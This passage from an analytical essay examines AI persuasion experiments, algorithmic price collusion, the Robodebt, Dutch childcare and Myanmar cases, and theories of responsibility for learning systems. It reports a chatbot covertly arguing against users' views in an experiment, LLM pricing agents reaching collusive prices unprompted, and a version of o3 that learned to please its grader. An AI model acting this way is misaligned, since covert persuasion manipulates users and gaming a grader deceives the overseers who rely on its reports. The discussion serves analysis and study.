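A chatbot can influence people more directly than a feed, by arguing with them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much money for a charity as canvassers from a fundraising firm. Much of their advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length.

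A chatbot may be able to change people's minds considerably even when its task is only to inform them. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations about conspiracy theories that participants believed. When the AI was not told to persuade and simply gave relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.62 points, with no detectable loss of effect compared with an AI told to persuade. An AI told to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was much less effective. But the researchers had arranged for each conversation to be about the person's conspiracy belief, which seldom happens with an everyday chatbot.

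Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

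| Treatment | Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. A firm's performative power depends on which changes are available to it. It could have great power over opinion if it could make every user sit through a debate, but far less if it has to wait for politics to come up. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over outside them.

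The experiment tested deliberate covert persuasion, so it does not directly measure unintended steering. It does make it less likely that ordinary chatbots could reshape political opinion by accident. A chatbot that was arguing for a particular side moved opinion by only a point in eight weeks, and one with a slight accidental slant would probably move it by less.

However, the experimenters gave the chatbot its aim and did not train it on what changed people's minds. An optimiser that learned from millions of conversations could discover methods nobody had thought of, as the thumbs-up experiment suggests. The average could also hide large effects on a few people. If 2 per cent of users had moved by 50 points and nobody else had moved, the average would still be one point. The result is not evidence that this happened, but it does not rule it out.

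The result also concerns opinions, but a system can steer what people do without changing what they think. The workers in the ranking town, for example, stay in their jobs though they haven't come to believe that quitting is wrong.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

The clearest evidence of correction after a disturbance comes from programs that set prices. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each possible action. They learned to charge more than competing sellers should be able to, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

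Suppose two petrol stations, each using a program to set its prices, charge £1.50 a litre and would charge £1.35 if they competed fully. One program tries £1.45 and wins most of the customers for a day. The other then cuts its price too, and both stations earn very little for the next week. After enough episodes like this, the first program estimates that cutting its price lowers profits over time. The second learns the same from its own attempts. Both can learn this from just a record of recent prices and profits, without any information that the other program exists.

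To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price after prices had settled at a high level. The other program cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and over the following rounds both prices gradually returned to about where they had been. Unlike the feed experiments, this meets the definition of control, because the programs' learned responses bring prices back. It also passes the test that separated the robot carrying a vase from the ball in the valley, because changing some of the programs' stored estimates would change the price they return to. Nobody chose that price, and it depends on both programs, so neither controls it alone.

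The evidence from real markets is less complete. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of petrol stations in Germany, many of which had adopted pricing software. In places with just two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software had just been better at judging what motorists would pay, one station should have gained from using it alone. The pattern suggests that the programs were responding to each other, as in the simulations. But higher margins alone are not evidence of correction. To find such evidence, researchers would have to observe an unexpected price cut and track how the rival's software responded.

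The German results also do not show what the owners intended. They bought the software to make more money, and some may have hoped that it would avoid price wars. Others may have noticed their margins rising and decided not to ask why.

Newer experiments use language models to set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes work by Fish and colleagues, who found that such models reached high prices without instructions to collude. The problem could spread with language models, because a shop can use one without first training it through years of trial and error.

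These high prices may be fragile, though. Economists have long predicted that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, and laboratory experiments with people have found the same. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that most of the research on algorithms concerns markets with two sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which high prices are harder to maintain when one seller is less patient than the other, because an impatient seller cares more about gaining customers today than about a price war next week. The paper also tests the model with agents built on the language model DeepSeek-R1. A market with many different sellers might therefore escape this kind of control, even if all of them used AI.

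The programs' control is also narrow. A motorist who pays 15p more per litre has fewer options, but she can still drive where she likes. The same mechanism would matter more if it set wages. Suppose the two largest care homes in the hypothetical town let software set pay, and each program has learned that the other will match any pay rise, leaving both homes with higher costs and no extra staff. Pay could then stay low without any agreement between the homes. To test whether the programs were holding it down, an investigator could ask one home to override its software and pay £1 an hour more for a month. If the other home raised its pay at once, and both programs returned pay to the old level afterwards, she would have evidence that the software was steering wages, even if neither home meant it to.

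## What public failures show about intent

Little is known about what the owners of the German petrol stations hoped their pricing software would do. More is known about some public failures, because inquiries made officials hand over their emails and answer questions under oath. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients who did not owe it, and the Dutch tax office ruined thousands of families in a campaign against benefit fraud. Investigators have also examined Facebook's part in spreading hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar.

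### Dividing a year by 26

From 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover what it thought were welfare overpayments. The budget measure that introduced it was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the earnings people had reported to it with those their employers had reported to the tax office.

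A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but her employer might report only a total for the year. The department estimated her fortnightly earnings by "income averaging", which assumes that people earn the same amount every fortnight. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) explains that, over a full year, this means dividing annual earnings by 26.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. (The real rules are more complicated.) She earned $26,000 in the year, so her average income is $1,000 a fortnight, and averaging applies that figure even to the fortnights when she had no work.

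| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit received | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, so she could get a bill for $6,435 even though she had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

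Cases like hers were bound to be common. Whiteford later analysed government data and found that almost nobody who worked while on these benefits earned a completely steady amount (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

### What the automation changed

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two records prompted only an inquiry. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that Robodebt put the burden of proof on recipients. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

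People could dispute a debt, but the department made this hard. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people towards a website that often failed. It asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many letters went to old addresses. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and the department calculated debts for the rest by averaging their annual earnings. Some people who did reply confirmed that their annual total was right without being warned that the department would then average it.

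One former student, whose case became known as Amato, found out about her debt when the government took her tax refund of about $1,700. It said she owed just over $3,200, plus a penalty. After she went to court, officials got the details from her employers and reduced the debt to $1.48.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach also notes many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

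None of this required sophisticated software. The program did not learn or search for anything, so it was not an optimiser, and in 2015 staff ran a manual version that relied on the same employer data. Automation mainly increased the number of cases, and Whiteford reports that "debt interventions" rose from 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 the following year. Automation also removed the officer who might have looked at the student's file and noticed that she had claimed nothing for six months.

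### What officials knew in 2015

The idea came from the department's compliance branch, which was under pressure to find savings. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a branch paper of June 2014 cited a section of the Social Security Act as permitting averaging, but the section permits it only in specific circumstances. The two officials who relied on it were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew then that the plan was unlawful. This is the best evidence that Robodebt began as a mistake.

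Other people soon noticed the mistake. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. The same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a brief saying that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary, and the committee approved it.

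Two investigations tried to establish who was responsible for that change. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan no longer used averaging or no longer needed a new law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which drew on more than 40 witnesses, was more cautious. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. But it accepted that some of his colleagues honestly saw the scheme as an extension of what the department had always done.

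The investigations also disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission, in a passage Beach quotes, said he knew the plan still involved averaging and allowed the cabinet to be misled by choosing not to ask why the legal warning had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him of corrupt conduct. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, his department had vouched for it, and he would probably have received a reassuring answer if he had asked.

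Both bodies had legal powers to obtain evidence, and the government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents. They still disagreed about what one minister had in mind, so an outsider should be wary of saying what the managers of a private platform did or did not intend.

Whiteford argued before either investigation that Robodebt was an intentional policy rather than a good one that went wrong, because the unlawful element was part of its design. He wrote that nobody who understood welfare law could realistically have thought the debts valid. That seems right, but many of the people involved did not understand welfare law. The anti-corruption report blames the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, along with a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure from a senior official. On this evidence, officials intended to recover money, and at least one intended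 to deceive his colleagues, but it does not follow that anyone set out to charge people for debts they did not owe.

### After the warnings of 2017

Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for what happened later. By January 2017, the press had reported false debts, a member of parliament had received more than 100 complaints, and a website was collecting people's stories. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent then, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the findings, the government instead attacked people who complained and insisted that the system had not changed.

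Several institutions could have stopped the scheme that year. Between April and September Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled five times that the government could not enforce a debt that relied only on annual income. The scheme continued, and in September the government did not renew his appointment. (Whiteford records the sequence, which does not by itself show why.)

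The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in January. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled that inquiry. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system was operating consistently with the law, which gave the government a reason to carry on. The Commission made findings of corrupt conduct against only Withnell and Wilson. It did not refer either for prosecution, because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

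The same report quotes the judge who approved the first compensation settlement in 2021. He thought the materials then before him did not show that ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and added that one should usually assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. This is sensible advice about a single decision, but Robodebt was a series of decisions over more than four years, so it could have been a stuff-up in 2015 and something worse by 2018.

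Beach had more evidence, because the Royal Commission had made thousands of documents public. The claimants had added an allegation of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to do harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. He thought the case was stronger for 2017 to 2019 than for 2015. But he was approving a settlement, so he did not have to decide whether any official had committed the tort.

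Individual lawsuits eventually ended the scheme. In the first, the department withdrew the debt, which left the court with nothing to rule on. Amato's case continued because the department refused to pay interest on the money it had taken. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and in November the government conceded.

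The 2021 settlement paid about $112 million. The settlement Beach approved in June 2026 totals $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation. People who repaid a debt they did not owe can take $1,750 without proving any loss, or claim more by showing the loss it caused them. In *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young reports about 125,000 registered claimants.

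### Who kept Robodebt going

Robodebt looks a little like control, because it recovered after disturbances. Public criticism led to a pause, new letters and a better website, but income averaging then resumed. The government also renamed the program twice without ending the averaging. Marken requires a controller to vary its means while keeping the same end, and Robodebt did this.

The savings target is the most likely explanation. The government had already counted the money in its budget, and in late 2016 it announced a further package worth $3.7 billion. Like the benefits office with a fixed budget, it had a reason to undo anything that reduced the amount it collected. But ministers and officials made those decisions, and they could have chosen otherwise. The evidence from 2017 onward therefore fits well with the view that only agents hold power. Structures help explain why so many people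 went along, since one department ran the scheme while another had the expertise to see that it was unlawful. The scheme may have felt like rule by nobody to someone with a false debt, but investigators could name people who were able to stop it.

It was also poor control, because the savings never reached the forecasts and the government had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

Australia may be repeating part of the mistake. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức TTXVN, describes a November 2026 warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group. The Centre's example is a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and assessors are not allowed to correct its results. A bill before parliament since September would require agencies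 to tell people when a system has made a decision automatically, explain the reasons and guarantee a review.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a legal rule did more damage than the software. Dutch parents can claim a childcare benefit, which the tax office pays in advance and checks later. For years the office reclaimed the entire benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their own share of the cost in full.

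Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000. The parents can show they paid €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit to match the €11,500 they can account for, so they would have to repay about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have to repay the full €10,000.

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the office €2.75 million.

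But in one of the best-known groups of cases, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it, without investigating each family. They did not need a model to do this. The tax office also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on little evidence, and then refused them an ordinary repayment plan. Later, people were slower to find intent in the tax office's own conduct.

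Parents could appeal, but for years the courts agreed with the tax office. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote a memo saying that the office had acted wrongly towards the agency's clients and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same families that August. The all-or-nothing rule stayed in force until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, decided that the law allowed proportionate recovery after all.

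A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office, and the government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry made similarly broad criticisms in 2024. By 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. By then Palmen had become the junior minister in charge of compensation.

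This case supports Hayward better than Robodebt does. Legislators wanted to stop fraud, officials applied the rule and judges deferred to what they thought the law required, so the harm did not depend on one deception. However, the Council of State later changed its reading of the same statute. Its judges could have done so earlier, and Lukes would say that this gave them power over the parents all along.

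### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. For most people online in Myanmar, Facebook was practically the whole internet. The company ranked posts largely by how likely users were to react to them, and posts that dehumanised the Rohingya circulated widely.

A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. The mission did not claim to have measured the effect, and called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence. It also regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in the country. That November, BSR, a consultancy that Facebook had hired, published its assessment, and Facebook accepted that it had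 not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence.

Neither document separates the effects of the ranking system from those of the rest of Facebook. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that ranking had actively amplified the hatred. It cited an internal company document about a video of Wirathu, a Buddhist monk known for his attacks on Muslims, which got more than 70 per cent of its views through automatic suggestions. This evidence is relevant because it shows how people came to see the video, but the company document dates from 2020, three years after the expulsions.

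Some evidence also suggests that ranking did not play a large role. The army had driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and a similar number in the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed. Soldiers in 2017 were following orders. In September of that year, people forwarded false warnings of imminent attacks to one another through Messenger, without any ranked feed. Ranking probably helped hatred reach more people, but nobody can say how much less violence there would have been without it.

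The evidence that Facebook was warned is clearer. In 2014 a false rape accusation spread on the platform, and two people died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. Reuters later found that in early 2015 the company had only two people reviewing Burmese posts. Users could report individual posts, but the Rohingya had no way to challenge how the system ranked posts. In August 2018 Facebook removed the accounts of the army's commander and other military figures.

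Myanmar is a doubtful example of control without intent because the army wanted to harm the Rohingya. Military personnel ran covert pages to spread propaganda, and Facebook's ranking system brought those pages an audience. The ranking system had no aim concerning the Rohingya, and there is no good evidence that Facebook's managers wanted them harmed.

### From mistake to knowing continuation

In each case the harm continued for years after someone had warned the organisation responsible.

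| Case | An early warning | What later changed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, late 2014 | Government conceded in court, November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Dutch benefits | Palmen's memo, March 2017 | Council of State ruling, October 2019 | About 2½ years |
| Facebook | Madden's talk, 2015 | Removal of military accounts, August 2018 | About 3 years |

The claim that nobody intended an outcome may be true of how a system started but misleading about why it continued. The date of the first warning does not settle when the claim became misleading, because a warning may reach only a few people, or people who do not believe it. The officials who received the 2014 advice on Robodebt, for example, were not the ministers who defended the scheme in 2017.

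Continuing after a warning is also different from intending the harm. The manager in the ranking town intends the fall in quitting only if her plan depends on it. Most of the officials behind Robodebt would presumably have been content to collect $1.7 billion from people who really owed it. If so, they at most foresaw that debts would be false or took the risk that they would be.

That defence weakens if there were never enough real debts to meet the target. The Royal Commission's overview says the earlier manual reviews had probably already recovered most of the money people owed for those years. An official who understood this, and still insisted on the full savings, would have needed people to pay debts that did not exist. The false debts would then have been a means to the savings, and so part of what the official intended. To show that anyone reasoned this way, an investigator would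 need evidence that the same person knew both how unreliable the averaged debts were and how little real debt was left.

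## Whether responsibility can be traced to human intentions

Officials chose to divide a year's earnings by 26, so investigators could ask what those officials knew about the rule. In the ranking town, nobody wrote a rule about quitting. The software learned from data to penalize it, and its engineers may have been as surprised as anyone else. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone is to blame for such harm, and about whether blame would depend on people's intentions or on something else.

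### What blame usually requires

Law and everyday morality both grade blame by state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have followed, has four levels. The first three, purpose, knowledge and recklessness, roughly match the earlier distinction between intending a harm, foreseeing it and risking it. The fourth is negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Someone who causes harm without even being negligent is not usually to blame for it, although some laws would still make her pay.

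Optimisers make each level harder to establish. The engineers in the ranking town were aiming for completed contracts, so trapping workers was not their purpose. They may neither have known of the danger nor consciously ignored it, because an optimiser can find methods that never occurred to its designers. Negligence is easier to allege, but it requires a standard of reasonable care, and engineers have had only a few years to agree on how to test a ranking system, compared with centuries for bridges.

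### Many hands

Blame is also hard to place when many people contribute to a harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about governments, where many officials shape a policy and each may have done very little or known only part of what was going on.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors contributed, as did the manufacturer's decision to leave out the hardware safety locks used in earlier models, its overconfident safety analysis, and error messages so frequent and obscure that operators got used to overriding them. Nissenbaum listed three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies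 own software while disclaiming liability for it.

AI companies now defend themselves by pointing to the number of parties involved. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, some of whom have sued it for discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue, that the features learned from different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up. Even if all of this is true, a rejected applicant who complains to the employer may hear that the software ranked her low, and if she then complains to Workday, she may hear that the employer made the decision.

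### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame, even when few people are involved. It assumes that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts. An ordinary machine's manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

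With a learning machine, perhaps neither of them is responsible. Matthias gives the example of a lift in an office tower that learns from its passengers' movements. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had been changing its own settings since it was installed. More careful programming would not have removed the problem either, because a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a growing number of harms that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

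Matthias's argument depends on how one describes the harm. Nobody could have predicted that this executive would be stranded on this day, but the manufacturer could have predicted that a lift of this kind would occasionally strand someone, and could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because they do not guarantee that the machine will avoid errors. He allows, however, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without adequate warnings. That concession matters more than he suggests, because much of what people would want to blame the makers of a ranking system for is releasing it without checking what it might do to people or telling anyone about the risk.

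### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four problems that, it argues, writers on this subject have treated as one.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | An automated car crashes, and none of the drivers, companies and regulators involved could have predicted or prevented it alone |
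| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the person it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient how her software reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A private contractor cannot or will not say why its software made mistakes over welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as part of their job and are able to do it | A manager sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effect on privacy is not her concern |

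These gaps do not all need the same remedy. Software that explained its diagnoses would help the doctor but would not change the manager's idea of her job. Some of the gaps can also arise without learning software, as when Robodebt left people unable to find out why they owed money.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a fatalist because he treats the gap as new and intractable. They also criticise "deflationists", who think it is neither new nor a serious problem. For example, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller note that a bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They would accept the same for AI, provided that its makers had reduced the risk to each person as far as they could. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this nearly assumes what it has to prove, since people still disagree about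 which precautions are reasonable for AI. That is fair, but people may come to agree. Once researchers have shown that hiring software can pick up a certain bias, checking for that bias becomes an ordinary precaution.

### Hilbert's layers of intention

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), published in PNAS in October, challenges the idea of a gap most directly. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues that people's intentions run through every machine-learning system from beginning to end.

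In ordinary programming, a person gives the computer data and a recipe for producing a result. In machine learning, a person gives it data and a goal, and the computer works out the recipe. Learning cannot start without the goal, and Hilbert says this holds for every type of machine learning. In supervised learning, people label examples and decide how to penalise wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, they decide what earns a reward. Most large language models begin by learning to predict the next piece of text, a task that people also chose. Even in "unsupervised" learning, which has no labels, a researcher has to choose a goal, such as compressing an image so that the computer can reconstruct it. When one model generates the rewards for another, somebody set up the first model.

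Further choices follow. Hilbert sorts them all into five layers, numbered from 0, which the ranking town can illustrate.

| Layer | What people choose | In the ranking town |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system optimises | Engineers choose completed contracts |
| 1. Training | Data, design and feedback | They train the system on records that include who has quit |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, audience and safeguards | The company ranks every worker in town and offers no appeal |
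| 3. Use | What users ask for and how they act on the answer | Employers make offers only to people near the top |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Nobody checks what happens to people who have quit |

The system's behavior therefore results from many people's intentions, even if none of them intended the harm. Hilbert would assign responsibility by asking three questions about each person: whether the relevant choice was theirs and how specific their intention was (attribution), whether the choice caused a foreseeable type of harm, and what share of the responsibility they should bear. People with more specific intentions bear more blame. Where people's intentions were vague, blame depends on what they knew or should have known, using the same scale from purpose down to negligence.

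He explains the grading with dice. Someone who makes a die with only one face knows how it will land, whereas the maker of a fair six-sided die has chosen only the odds. Suppose rolling the same number five times in a row causes some damage. The chance of this in any five rolls is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08 per cent. (Hilbert's figure of 0.01 per cent is roughly the chance of rolling one particular number five times.) If a million people each roll the die five times, about 770 of them will suffer the damage. The maker cannot predict who they will be, but could warn everyone or design a different die.

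Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates to be 630,000 people. The company therefore cannot claim to be surprised that such people use ChatGPT, though the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. The estimate is a good answer to Matthias's dismissal of statistics, because a company that knows roughly how many people are at risk can take precautions without knowing who they are.

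Hilbert thinks the chain of intentions would break only if a system replaced its objective with one that did not result from any human choice, and he says no existing system can do this. The version of o3 that learned to please its grader would not break the chain, because people at OpenAI chose the training that produced that aim.

### Four lawsuits

Hilbert also uses four cases to argue that American courts are already moving towards his principle by different legal routes. He has given expert evidence in litigation over social media and AI, and he thanks a lawyer who represents families in such cases. That is a reason to check his account of the cases, but not to dismiss his argument.

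In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent. The jurors also found that the companies knew of the danger to minors and failed to warn of it adequately, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. They awarded her $6 million and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. Half of the award was punitive, because the jury decided that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Malice in Californian law includes conscious disregard for other people's safety, so the jury did not have to find that anyone wanted to hurt her. The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July and YouTube said that it would, according to the Los Angeles Times'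 *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

*Anderson v. TikTok* concerns Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl who died in December 2021 after copying a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from claims over what their users post. But in August 2024 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, allowed her mother to sue. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Delco mom can sue TikTok for her daughter’s death* (2024) reports that the judges treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech. EPIC's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* stresses that they did not find TikTok liable. In a separate opinion, covered in The Independent's *A 10-year-old girl died during the viral ‘blackout challenge.’*, one judge wrote that the law does not protect "knowing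 distribution" of harmful videos, focusing on what TikTok knew rather than what it was trying to achieve.

The court in *Mobley v. Workday* has not yet decided whether Workday did anything wrong, so Hilbert is mistaken in describing it as a case in which a court held a company liable for its screening software. In June 2026 the judge let most of the claims go forward. One of them, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, is that the software can treat gaps in someone's work history as a sign of disability. In November Workday asked her not to let potentially millions of applicants sue as a group, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 who had already joined a claim about age. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that she will hold a hearing in March.

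Even if the applicants win, the case may not help Hilbert much. They are relying on "disparate impact", according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. They can therefore win by showing that the tools produced significantly worse results for certain groups, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate.

The last case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, followed the suicide of a fourteen-year-old boy who had become deeply attached to chatbots made by Character.AI. In 2025 the judge declined, at that stage, to treat what the chatbots wrote as protected speech. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the company, its founders and Google settled the case in January 2026, along with four others. Because they settled, no court will decide who was responsible.

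These cases show that a company cannot end a lawsuit just by pointing out that software selected or generated the content. They are weaker evidence that courts are converging on intention as the basis for responsibility, because the one verdict rests on negligence and knowledge, and the Workday claims require neither knowledge nor intent.

### Where the chain is hard to follow

Hilbert accepts that four practical problems remain:

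- When one company supplies the data, another trains the model and a third deploys it, a court may struggle to work out each one's share.
- Victims may be unable to prove which design choice harmed them, because the model is opaque and the company holds the records.
- The law on faulty products mostly looks at a product as it was when sold, but customers can remove an AI system's safeguards later.
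- Lawsuits take years, and by the time one ends, the company may have replaced the product several times.

He suggests, among other things, that when harm of a foreseeable type occurs, the company should have to prove that it took enough care. He also proposes a specialist agency that could act before anyone is hurt. These proposals assume that somebody is responsible and that the difficulty is proving it or acting on it in time.

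Even when harm can be traced to a human intention, whoever is responsible may be unable to answer for it. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Its objective could still be traced to a human intention, but nobody would be left to carry out the duty of care in Hilbert's last layer. The example of the dead legislator and his automata raised the same difficulty for the view that only agents dominate.

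### Intention or foresight

It is hard to dispute that people choose the objectives of machine-learning systems, but they can intend an objective without intending its effects. Hilbert himself cites software that American health systems used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its designers had it predict how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had received less care, so the software underestimated their needs. Giving Black patients less care was neither the designers' aim nor a means of predicting costs, since the software would have predicted costs just as well if those patients had received extra care anyway.

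Hilbert tries to close this gap by citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to pretend one does not intend the means one has chosen. But her remark does not apply to side effects. In the same essay, *War and Murder*, she also insists on the distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee.

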